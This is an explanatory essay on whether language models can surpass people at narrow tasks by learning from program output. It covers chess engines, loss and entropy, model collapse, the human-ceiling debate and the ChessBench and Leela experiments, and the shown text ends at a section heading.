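# How language models can surpass people at narrow tasks by learning from the output of programs

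## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. People wrote most of the text that such models learn from, but programs produced some of it, and a few of those programs do their one job better than any person. For example, suppose a collection of web text includes many games that Stockfish, a free chess program no human player can match, played against copies of itself. Stockfish chose the moves, even if a person posted the games online. During training, the model receives the opening moves of one of these games and has to predict the next one. To predict consistently well in positions that have never occurred before, it has to work out the moves that Stockfish chose. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short post on an online forum, uses this case to argue against the view that a model of human-written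 text must stay within human ability.

The claim is that a model that learns only to predict text can become better than the best people at a narrow task, if some of the text is the output of a program that is already better than they are. The post allows that the network may be unable to hold a good chess engine at all. It argues only that human authorship of the web doesn't prove a human limit (whether there is such a limit is a separate dispute). The post also gives two meanings for "learning chess". The first is that the network's weights contain something that works as an engine. The second is that someone could build a strong player by giving the model the heading of a Stockfish game and the moves so far, then playing whatever move it predicts. The second can be tested by playing games, without examining the network.

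### Programs as sources of data

Machine output is data computed by a program other than a language model, and that program is its generator. Generators fall roughly into three kinds. A numerical program calculates an answer from an input, as Stockfish calculates a move from a chess position and an equation solver calculates the roots of an equation. A simulator steps a model of a system forward in time, as when a program integrates the Lorenz equations, a small set of equations with chaotic behaviour. A statistical procedure estimates quantities from data, as a regression routine does when it prints a table of coefficients, or draws artificial data from a chosen distribution. Machines surpassed people at some of this work long ago. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, mentions floating-point arithmetic as a narrow domain where this happened.

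Commenters on the forum post gave other examples of text that is hard to predict with human knowledge alone, such as the results sections of scientific papers and records of stock prices. These fall outside the definition because they record events in the world, which no program computed. Text written by another language model also falls outside it, although a machine produced it.

### How a model reads, learns and answers

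A language model works on tokens, the units into which software cuts a text before the network receives it. In general-purpose models, a token is typically a word or part of one. A chess model can use far fewer distinct tokens. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes networks whose tokens are the 32 characters needed to write down a game, and which were trained only to predict the next character. Chess notation records a game exactly but doesn't show the board. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) points out that a model that predicts moves has to track where the pieces stand, produce legal moves, and learn enough strategy to predict the move actually played.

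Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large corpus. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller dataset. The chess networks just described went through neither stage in the usual sense, because their developers trained them from scratch only on game records.

The network runs once from input to output to produce each token. This run, called a forward pass, uses a fixed amount of computation however hard the chess position is. The chess engine Stockfish searches, examining a great many possible continuations before it moves. A model that imitates Stockfish therefore has to match, in a few forward passes, the results that Stockfish got by searching.

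A forward pass produces a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how the software picks from it. If three candidate moves have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the software picks them in those proportions at temperature 1. The chance of picking the most likely move rises to 0.78 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.999 at 0.1.

### What the training loss measures

At each point in a text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the loss comes out in bits: a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/4 two bits. The average over text from a given source is the cross-entropy, and it splits exactly into two parts. Writing p for the source's probabilities and q for the model's,

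H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the source and D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the model's divergence from the source. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the source's. The entropy, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses, is a property of the data and not of the model. More parameters and more data therefore shrink the divergence and leave the entropy where it was, a floor that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies with the best loss any model could have. Nothing in the identity depends on the data being language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies it to jets, the sprays of particles that physicists study in collisions.

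Even the best possible model of human prose has an average loss well above zero. Suppose that after the words "for dinner she cooked", writers continue with "pasta" half the time, "rice" a quarter of the time and "fish" a quarter of the time. The entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. A model that assigns probabilities of 1/4 to pasta, 1/4 to rice and 1/2 to fish has an average loss of ½·2 + ¼·2 + ¼·1 = 1.75 bits. Training can remove the extra quarter of a bit but not the other 1.5 bits, because the preceding words do not determine what she cooked.

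If the text is "17 × 24 =" followed by a calculator's answer, only one continuation is possible, so the entropy is zero. A model that gives 408 a probability of 1/4 has a loss of two bits, one that gives it 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and both losses are entirely the model's error. For human text, *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that nobody can tell from the loss alone how much of it is inherent and how much is excess; finding out requires asking people. When the text is the output of a deterministic program and the model can see the program's input, the loss measures how much the model has left to learn.

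The condition about the input matters because the text may omit something that affects the program's output. If two versions of an engine each played half the games in a corpus, and they prefer different moves in some position, the next move in an unlabelled game has one bit of entropy. Labelling the game with the engine's version removes that entropy. Time limits, search depth and random seeds also add entropy when the text omits them.

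A floor of zero also doesn't guarantee that a real network can reach it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Its clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the entropy in the ordinary sense is 128 bits, but nearly all of the million bits look like coin tosses to an observer limited to feasible computation. Printing the seed next to the output would bring the entropy to zero, but a network would still have to carry out the generator's computation to use the seed. In chaotic simulations, which fall between the calculator and the cipher, a network can learn the overall pattern of states that the system visits but can't predict the exact state far ahead.

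In the same paper, Finzi and colleagues conclude that running a program creates something new to learn for an observer with limited computation. This answers an objection from classical information theory, in which deterministic processing cannot add information, so the output of a short program should contain almost nothing worth learning. That view is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which used no human games, only the rules and a learning procedure that is simple to describe, and ended up as a large network with superhuman play. If Finzi and colleagues are right, the fact that a program is short is no reason to avoid training on its output.

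### Why text from language models is a different case

Text from a language model reproduces that model's divergence from its source. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before. Rare things disappear first, because a sample can miss them. Suppose a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the source's phrases, and the next generation learns from a sample of 500. The probability that the sample lacks the phrase is about 0.61. If it does, a model that copies the sample exactly gives the phrase no probability, and later generations cannot recover it. Imperfect fitting adds more errors at every step. In the experiment, fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy,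 so lower is better) from 115 to 34. When later generations learned only from their predecessors' text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random tenth of the original text, the rise was minor.

Researchers have since disagreed about how much this "model collapse" threatens ordinary practice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term across 28 publications, and objected that many prominent results assume developers delete all earlier data at each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when generated text accumulates alongside the real text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible.

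Whether training on the output of an engine or solver risks collapse depends on whether that engine or solver changes over time. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) draw models and data sources as points, with an arrow from each source to whatever learns from it. A source that learns from nothing never changes, and they treat it as stable. A model is at risk of collapse if it learns from other models and no path of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Wu and colleagues do not discuss chess engines, but an engine seems to fit their description of a stable source. A given version of Stockfish plays no worse after language models have imitated it, so errors do not build up through repeated copying. A model can still copy the engine's mistakes, and errors could build up again if the web filled with games that language models had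 played under Stockfish's name.

### Three strengths of evidence

The cleanest experiments train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on the output of programs. If the transformer learns the skill, this shows that next-token prediction can teach it to a network of that size. But that network uses its whole capacity for one task, so the result is only weak evidence about a model that must also predict other kinds of text, such as recipes and court judgments.

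Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on machine output comes closer to the claim, since the same weights must handle both the skill and general language. The conditions are still favourable, because a researcher has chosen and cleaned the data and supplied it in concentrated form.

The full claim is about a general corpus in which machine output is a small share that nobody has singled out, and only a skill learned under those conditions would confirm it. Such a corpus makes the skill much harder to learn. If one token in 10,000 belongs to an engine game, a model that cuts its loss on those tokens by one bit lowers its average loss by only 0.0001 bits, and using the same capacity on other text may lower it more. The corpus will also contain games by weak players, so the best prediction for an unlabelled game is a blend of good and bad moves. The heading in the forum post's prompt matters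 for this reason, since it identifies the game as one between two Stockfish engines. A strong result from a model trained from scratch can show that the mechanism exists, but not whether any general model has used it.

### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" means little unless the writer says which humans the system is compared with. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls the term vague, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses large collectives of experts as its bar for superintelligence.

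For narrow tasks, the lowest bar is a lay person without aids. It can be very low, since few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. The next is an unaided expert, which is the comparison most people have in mind for chess. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, passed that bar in 1997 by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An expert with tools is a higher bar. A grandmaster with Stockfish on a laptop already has the program whose output trained the model, so a model could beat every unaided player alive and still be of no use to that grandmaster. The highest bar is the best existing program. A model that imitates its source perfectly only equals it. Scoring above every source of its training data is what researchers call transcendence, a stronger claim that needs its own evidence. In the claim about learning from program output, "superhuman" means better than the best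 people, usually working unaided, at a stated task under stated conditions.

Even careful scales classify some borderline systems differently. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by the percentile of skilled adults they match and reserves "superhuman" for those that outperform all humans. It puts Stockfish in that class and Deep Blue one level below, at the 99th percentile, whereas Google DeepMind's 2025 report counts Deep Blue as an early superhuman system.

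Chess has a common measure of strength, the Elo rating, which is computed from game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64 percent, and one rated 200 points higher about 76 percent. This prediction holds only within one pool of players. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest any person has reached, comes from games between people, while Stockfish's rating of roughly 3650 comes from a list of engines that play each other. Stockfish is certainly stronger, but the difference between these ratings does not show by how much.

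In other comparisons, the human baseline is often a poor measure of what people can do. Researchers long measured programs that play Atari video games against a standard human score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compared that score with human world records and found that the median record was about 4,400 percent of it. Rainbow, a well-known game-playing program, had a median of 200 percent, which is "superhuman" by the usual standard but far below the best people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found similar problems in tests of language understanding. On one reading task, the human baseline came from online workers paid an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, people answered 100 questions, 3 percent of the set used to test the systems.

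*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took part, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. If a study of a program's output has no human participants, its claim of superhuman skill needs both a separate comparison between people and the program and a measurement of how close the model comes to the program.

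## Does learning to predict text stop at human level?

The human ceiling is the claim that a model trained to predict human text cannot exceed human ability. The argument is that a model can predict human text by modelling the people who wrote it, so training never requires knowledge or skill that people lack. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so no web page contains it, and a model can predict the web without knowing it. The same goes for proofs of theorems that no mathematician has managed to prove. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* presents this argument in order to reject it. The AGI Friday newsletter article *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* calls it a common argument, and its author admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

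A more careful version of the argument gives a reason why language models should differ from other machines. Chess engines went straight past the best players because nothing in their design singles out a grandmaster's strength, whereas a language model, on this view, is good at explaining physics because it emulates people who explain physics. Its progress should therefore slow somewhere near the level of the best people, and it would be a mistake to extend the steep improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond that level. The argument covers skills that the model copies from its text, such as giving legal advice, but not the training process's skill at finding patterns. It also leaves open that fine-tuning towards a measured goal, or software that splits a problem into many calls to the model, could carry a system past people. On this view, even a perfect predictor would need superhuman ability,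 but real networks probably don't come close to perfection.

People who reject the ceiling may mean that the training loss keeps falling as skill rises past the human level, that a real network trained in the usual way acquires the skill, or that a user can bring the skill out with a prompt. Each of these claims can be true without the next, since training may never produce a skill that would lower the loss, and a network may have a skill that no prompt brings out. Most replies to the ceiling argument concern only the first claim.

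### What the loss rewards

The best-known reply comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that text can be much harder to predict than to write. One of his examples uses a hash function, a program that turns any text into a string of fixed length, called a hash. Computing the hash takes an instant, but nobody has a practical way to recover the text from it. Suppose someone publishes a list of passwords, each with its hash printed in front. The person writing the list picks a password, runs the program and puts the result first, but a model predicting the list has to get from the hash to the password. If the passwords are eight random lower-case letters, a model that can't do this has a loss of about 38 bits on each one (8 × log₂ 26), compared with zero for a model that could.

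Yudkowsky gives a similar example with prime numbers. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8633, 89, 97", but predicting the 89 requires factoring 8633. He says that GPT will not manage this for large primes, and a network cannot realistically learn to invert a good hash either. The examples show only that an author's ability does not limit what the loss rewards.

Scientific papers are a more ordinary kind of text that also rewards predictions people can't make. Researchers run an experiment because they don't know how it will come out, but a model that has read the methods section gets a lower loss if it can predict the results. Chance and unrecorded conditions limit how far the loss can fall, because they leave some of the result unpredictable.

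Yudkowsky also denies that training on human errors makes a model as error-prone as people. He argues that an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes can perform them without sharing his weakness. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a reply to the post the next day that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it. He added that predicting someone's random errors would waste a network's limited capacity. His reply makes it likely that a real model will pick up some human weaknesses, but it doesn't show that models must stop at human level.

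*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* uses Stockfish games to illustrate that the process that produces web text includes everything people interact with and report, and that the person typing is only the last step. The hash example follows the same logic, but the chess example is much more useful. Stockfish runs on an ordinary computer, so we know a machine can play that well, whereas nobody has a feasible method of inverting hashes. Whether a language model can learn to play at that level is therefore a real question, which the post explicitly leaves open.

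A commenter on Yudkowsky's post defended the idea of a human-level ceiling with a chess example. He argued that a model trained on every game people have played, but on no games played by computers, would learn to predict what Magnus Carlsen would do in a given position and would lose badly to Stockfish. That is plausible, but the example leaves out the computer games that the Stockfish argument relies on. The ceiling he describes therefore comes from the choice of training data rather than from learning by prediction.

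Another reply to the careful version of the ceiling argument is that the argument applies only to text that comes from people. If the same network is trained on a weather station's readings, its accuracy will have no particular relation to how well people forecast those readings. The same is true of web server logs, the error traces that crashing programs print, and sequences of nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Not all of these are machine output, but none is written by people, and the argument sets no limit on how well a model can predict such text where it appears in an ordinary corpus.

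### What a network can acquire

Kulveit's main objection was to Yudkowsky's further claim that predicting text is harder than being a human. He agreed that the task does not cap out at human intelligence, but argued that knowing what a loss function rewards in principle tells us very little about what a system will do. For example, people try to predict winning lottery numbers because a win would pay so well, but they still can't do it. People and language models both have limited resources to spend on prediction, and what they learn depends on those limits, on how they are built and on the data they receive. In the later exchanges under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit made clear that he was not disputing the broad argument that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. Yudkowsky's examples leave open how far any actual network will improve in response to that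 incentive.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sharpened the objection in the same discussion with the example of a rock paper scissors game in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, which makes the game extremely hard, but a program that wins a third of its games has shown no more skill than random play. The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is therefore no evidence about the ability of a system that is far from perfect at it.

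A more specific obstacle is that a model does a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass, while people may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict token by token. A forward pass has plenty of room for stored answers and quick rules of thumb, but little for long procedures, such as dividing one number of several hundred digits by another. How much this limits a model at a skill like chess depends on how much of an engine's search it can replace with stored patterns.

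Some defenders of prediction see a language model as a simulator of whatever produced its text. On this view, the limit on what it can learn is the structure that all the examples jointly imply, which may go well beyond the best single example. Suppose one traveller's diary describes a walk from A through B to C, and another's describes a walk from D through B to E. Together the diaries imply a route from A to E that neither traveller took. A predictor could exceed every one of its sources in this way, though proponents admit that the knowledge may be hard to extract. Like the hash example, this argument describes what a perfect learner could infer and leaves open what actual networks learn.

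An objection from 2025 is that even a perfect learner may not be able to infer enough, because a body of text is usually consistent with many accounts of what caused it. After the numbers 2, 4, 8 the next could be 16, if each number doubles the last, or 14, if the steps grow by two. Scientists settle such questions by experiment, but a model that only reads cannot run experiments. Web text is noisy and has many authors, so even the best possible inference may leave probability spread over many hypotheses. This seems a serious problem for the hope that a model will learn unknown science from old papers. It seems a much smaller one for learning from programs, because a researcher can run a program on more inputs to find out which rule it follows, and add the results to the corpus.

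The same critic holds that better prediction of the web brings a model closer to the web, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. He grants that prediction could probably produce superhuman ability if the data contained enough examples of it, but he questions where anyone would get them. Nobody knows where to get such examples for general intelligence, but chess engines have already produced them by playing games. His position is therefore compatible with the Stockfish argument on narrow tasks where a strong program can generate the examples.

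### What a prompt can draw out

The strongest objection from the critic of 2025 is that, as a model improves, its predictions generally agree with the truth for a while and then diverge from it wherever the text is wrong. Suppose a model had worked out the cure for a disease that no doctor can cure, and a user typed "The cure for this disease is". On real web pages, those words come before quackery, speculation or an admission that no cure exists, so a good predictor would continue with one of these. Presenting the prompt as a medical textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, because the pages that open this way today are mostly fiction. Fine-tuning the model to answer questions makes it imitate a helpful expert instead of an anonymous web author, but the expert's knowledge is limited to that of the examples.

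Finding a prompt that leads to superhuman work is much less of a problem for skills that come from program output. The corpus already contains headings for chess games between two Stockfish engines, and strong moves follow them. The model needs only to predict what usually comes next. But it predicts Stockfish's move, including the occasional mistake, rather than the best move.

Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, thought prompts could do more than this, because text often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If a corpus names the winner at the top of each chess game, a user can write that White wins and let the model supply White's moves. Shlomi expected a good enough predictor to play superhuman chess under this prompt. He may have been too hopeful, because White also wins when Black plays badly, and a corpus of club games contains many such wins. The prompt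 would have to imply that both sides play well.

Christiano compared asking a model to predict how a news story will end with asking it to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the ending. He thought each approach was better in some respects. Direct prediction draws on patterns that people don't know they know, while the written reasoning copies steps that work for the model because they work for people. He expected the copied reasoning to be the better choice for most useful tasks. A model that depends on copied human reasoning is less likely to go far beyond human level than one that predicts an engine's moves directly.

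A skill that the prompt brings out may also fail over a long answer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that errors accumulate when a model builds on its own output. In the simplest form of the argument, each token has a probability e of being wrong, so an answer of n tokens has no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, that probability is about 82 percent for 200 tokens and less than 1 percent for 5,000. An error can also make later errors more likely. If a model wrongly writes that a chess queen has been captured, it is then continuing a kind of text that almost never appears in chess books, and it may go on as if the queen were gone.

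The formula's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are never corrected, since a model can notice a mistake and correct it in later text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also argues that critics confuse two problems. One arises in use, when the model continues from its own errors and cannot go back. The other arises in training, when the model sees the correct preceding tokens at every step and may still fail to learn the task. LeCun's argument is about the first problem, which is a real concern for whole games of chess but hardly matters for a skill whose answer is a single number.

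### People against models at next-token prediction

Language models already do better than people at predicting the next token of text. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared the two on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first experiment, 60 people guessed each next token in random passages on a website, seeing the right answer after every guess. They were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. Over 18,530 guesses they averaged 29 percent correct. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got 56 percent, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with well under a thousandth as many parameters, did better than every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between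 26 and 32 percent.

However, models learn to assign probabilities rather than name the single most likely word, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for some 50,000 tokens. Asking many people for the next word and counting their answers doesn't solve the problem, because rare words usually don't appear. If 41 people answer, a word with a true probability of one in a thousand will be missing about 96 percent of the time. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, identify this low resolution as one reason why probabilities from models predict reading effort better than counts of human guesses do.

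The second experiment therefore asked people to compare two tokens at a time. Each participant read a passage of up to 120 tokens and saw the real next token beside one that GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, had generated. The participant then chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, that a given token was the real one. Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. If y is the real token and h is the person's probability for each token x, then

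h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including y itself. With only three tokens to choose from, someone who finds y twice as likely as one rival and four times as likely as the other gives it a probability of 1/(1 + ½ + ¼), or about 0.57. For the real vocabulary, Shlegeris and colleagues sampled rivals from GPT-2 small and corrected for how often it would propose each one.

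The 54 participants made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small. This estimate is much less reliable than the accuracy figure. The method treats all participants as if they had the same probabilities in mind and penalizes poor calibration severely, and some participants found the scoring confusing. These problems make people look worse than they are. The small number of sampled alternatives has the opposite effect, and in tests on models it understated the loss by up to half a bit. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity is high, but they don't claim to know exactly how high.

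The models' lead over people in accuracy was considerably smaller when the test included only tokens that are whole words. People may have done worse on the full test because it split words in unfamiliar ways. Keeping only whole words may also have removed many rare names, which models know and people don't. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* similarly suggests that models may win because they store more general knowledge, and adds that a good next-token predictor can still be bad at planning.

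Later work supports the explanation from memory. Language models used to match human reading times more closely as they got better at prediction, but from around 2022 further improvement made the match worse. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that this happened because current models predict words that readers cannot. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is likely to have learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, which many readers have never heard or have forgotten. Models also retain the text in front of them without decay, so when a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities near one, while people predict them less accurately.

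This is a counterexample to the simplest version of the human-level ceiling, because the models learned from human text and became better than people at predicting it. People have little reason to practise prediction, since writing a good sentence requires finding only one acceptable continuation, not weighing all of them. But sceptics can fairly call this a special case, because next-token prediction is the exact task the models trained on and hardly anyone needs it done for its own sake. Much of the advantage also comes from remembering more, and databases could already recall more facts than any person by the early 1970s.

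One participant in the forum debate wrote that next-token prediction was the only superhuman ability of language models that anyone had clearly demonstrated, and asked for other examples. Someone suggested base64, a code in which programs write data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so that the Gettysburg Address begins "Rm91ciBzY29y". A model could probably continue the encoded speech better than any person, though the person who suggested it reported no test. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought the question no longer had practical importance by 2024, because developers had stopped training models only to predict human text. The participant who had asked for examples knew of no test of whether learning to predict text stops at human level, but thought one should be fairly easy to run in a narrow domain with synthetic data. Chess is an obvious candidate, since engines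 outplay every person and can produce as many games as a researcher wants.

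## Can a transformer learn chess from the output of a chess engine?

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers from scratch on positions that Stockfish had evaluated, then had them play without searching. "Amortized" means that the engine does the computationally heavy search once, while producing the training data, so that the network can later give similar answers quickly. The largest network also played people, so its skill can be compared directly with theirs.

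### How an engine's judgements become a dataset

The dataset, ChessBench, starts from 10 million games that people played on Lichess, a free chess website. Ruoss and colleagues kept only the positions and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million. They ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and recorded its estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move, called an action-value. ChessBench has 15.3 billion action-values, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute. The network had to predict only Stockfish's output, not the moves that people played.

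Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues turned a score of c centipawns into a win percentage with a formula from Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 · c))

An advantage of one pawn converts to a 59 percent chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns to 75 percent. The researchers then divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, and trained the network to predict the right bin. This is very similar to predicting a token, because in both cases the network assigns probabilities to the items on a fixed list. The loss was cross-entropy, except that the target gave some weight to neighbouring bins, so that the loss was smaller for a near miss than for a large error. The change made little difference. In a test with small networks, those trained with it solved 82.0 percent of chess puzzles,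 compared with 80.6 percent for those trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

The network reads a position as text, in a standard notation called FEN. The first 64 characters of the text give the contents of the squares, and the rest record whose turn it is, which castling moves are still allowed and a few similar details. A position takes 77 tokens, and one more token represents a move. Unlike a game record, FEN shows the board directly, but it leaves out the earlier positions of the game. These matter because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time.

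### Three things to predict

Ruoss and colleagues compared networks trained on three targets. An action-value network takes a position and a move, and predicts which bin Stockfish's estimated win percentage for that move falls into. A program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected win percentage. A state-value network takes only a position and predicts the chance of winning for the player whose turn it is. The program runs this network on the position after each legal move and plays the move that gives the opponent the lowest predicted chance of winning. An imitation network takes a position and predicts the move that Stockfish ranked highest, and the program plays the legal move with the highest predicted probability.

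Only the imitation network chooses a move in a single forward pass, while the other two need about 30, one for each legal move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this method, in which a move is chosen by evaluating the positions that could result, as emulating a search one move deep. That is very shallow compared with the search by Stockfish, which examines many thousands of positions in 50 milliseconds.

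The choice of target had a large effect. Small networks trained on the same million games solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles with action-values, 77.5 percent with state-values and 65.7 percent with imitation. Action-values did best partly because they provide more training data, with about 30 per position compared with one state-value. When every network received 40 million training examples, action-values and state-values produced equally strong players, but imitation still produced a player about 250 rating points weaker.

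Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best move alone contains too little information. It doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or would have lost the queen. The record of a game between two engines usually gives only the moves they played, so a language model trained on such records in web text learns from the least informative of the three targets.

### Strong against people, weaker against programs

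The largest ChessBench network has 270 million parameters and learned from the full set of action-values. In blitz games on Lichess, where players have a few minutes each, its rating was 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, given the same 50 milliseconds per legal move used to label the data, was rated 2713 against programs there. With a gap of 414 points, the network would be expected to score about 8 percent of the points in a match against Stockfish, the engine it learned from. On a set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 95.4 percent and Stockfish 99.8 percent.

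Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference between the network's two ratings. People on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign when they are hopelessly behind, whereas programs play on, and the network is bad at finishing games it has practically won. Finally, programs may punish its mistakes more severely.

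Strong human players who analysed the games found evidence for the last explanation. The network plays aggressively and often gives up material to attack the king, and some of these sacrifices are unsound. In one game it sacrificed a piece, which Stockfish's analysis showed was a mistake, but the human opponent missed the precise moves needed to gain an advantage and blundered six moves later. Chess programs do find such refutations, and most of the network's losses to them came from a single tactical blunder.

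The Lichess rating of 2895 can't be compared with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, which comes from a different pool of players. Ruoss and colleagues claim only that the network plays at grandmaster level, and only against people. More than a thousand people hold the grandmaster title, so a network could play at that level without being able to beat the best of them. The rating is also based on only 174 blitz games against whoever chose to play, and short time limits handicap people much more than they handicap a network. Stockfish also helped to finish some games. When the network's five best moves all had win percentages above 99, a program checked this with Stockfish and then played the move that Stockfish rated best. A slower match against leading grandmasters would be a much better test of whether the network is superhuman, but Ruoss and colleagues didn't hold one.

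### Size, data and memorisation

Bigger networks played better. In a tournament among the programs, the networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters were rated 2025, 2259 and 2299. More data helped too. With only 10,000 games to learn from, networks of 7 million parameters or more started to overfit, fitting their training examples at the expense of new positions. They did not overfit with 100,000 games or more.

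More accurate training data made no clear difference. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move, and small networks trained on the results solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles, compared with 84.0 percent for the original time limit. Stockfish's accuracy therefore probably didn't limit networks of that size. Adding layers helped only up to a point. With the number of parameters held fixed, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent. More layers allow more consecutive steps of computation, which should help with anything resembling a search, but a network also has to learn to use the extra layers.

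Memorised answers can explain very little of the network's score on the puzzles. About 15 percent of the ordinary test positions also occur in the training data, mostly because so many games begin in the same way, but only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions do. Even if the network had memorised all of those, they would account for at most 1.33 points of its 95.4 percent score. Nearly every new game also soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded before, so a player that relied on memory could not play well after the opening.

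Removing duplicate positions was very important. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network on data in which each position appeared as often as it does in real games, its puzzle score dropped from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. They think the score dropped because the network saw less variety. A web corpus that contains millions of chess games repeats popular openings, so a language model trained on it may face the same problem.

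### An engine that taught itself

Transformers can also learn chess without Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, learns from games against itself, and its recent networks are transformers. For every move, a search guided by the current network explores possible continuations and counts how often it tried each move. The network then learns to predict these counts as proportions, along with the result of the game. If a search tries one move 420 times, another 120 times and a third 60 times, the targets are 70, 20 and 10 percent. The improved network guides the next round of searches, so the search that generates the training data improves along with the network.

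Monroe and Chalmers, who helped to develop these transformers, trained their networks on a fixed collection of 500 million such games from an earlier version of Leela. The largest has 243 million parameters and can choose its move in a single forward pass. In 1,000 games against DeepMind's largest ChessBench network, it earned a rating of 2347 to its opponent's 2299. The two networks solved the same share of puzzles, but Leela's used only about a thirtieth as much computation per move.

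This shows that a single forward pass can do much better than the imitation networks in ChessBench suggest. The result fits the suspicion that a best-move label contains too little information, because Leela's network learned how much of the search went to each move. But Leela's network also learned from more games and had a design adapted to chess, which lets it learn, for example, that distant squares on the same diagonal are related. In small networks, this design raised the accuracy of predicting the search's top move from 57.4 to 59.3 percent, a slightly larger gain than doubling the network's size would have given.

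Leela's networks have also correctly evaluated positions that Stockfish misjudged. In a computer tournament, Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break through. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still estimated that it was seven pawns ahead, and its estimate stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves. The game was a draw. The largest of Monroe and Chalmers's networks gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent and rated a draw the most likely result. A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations would presumably have learned the same mistake.

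### A language model that reads only games

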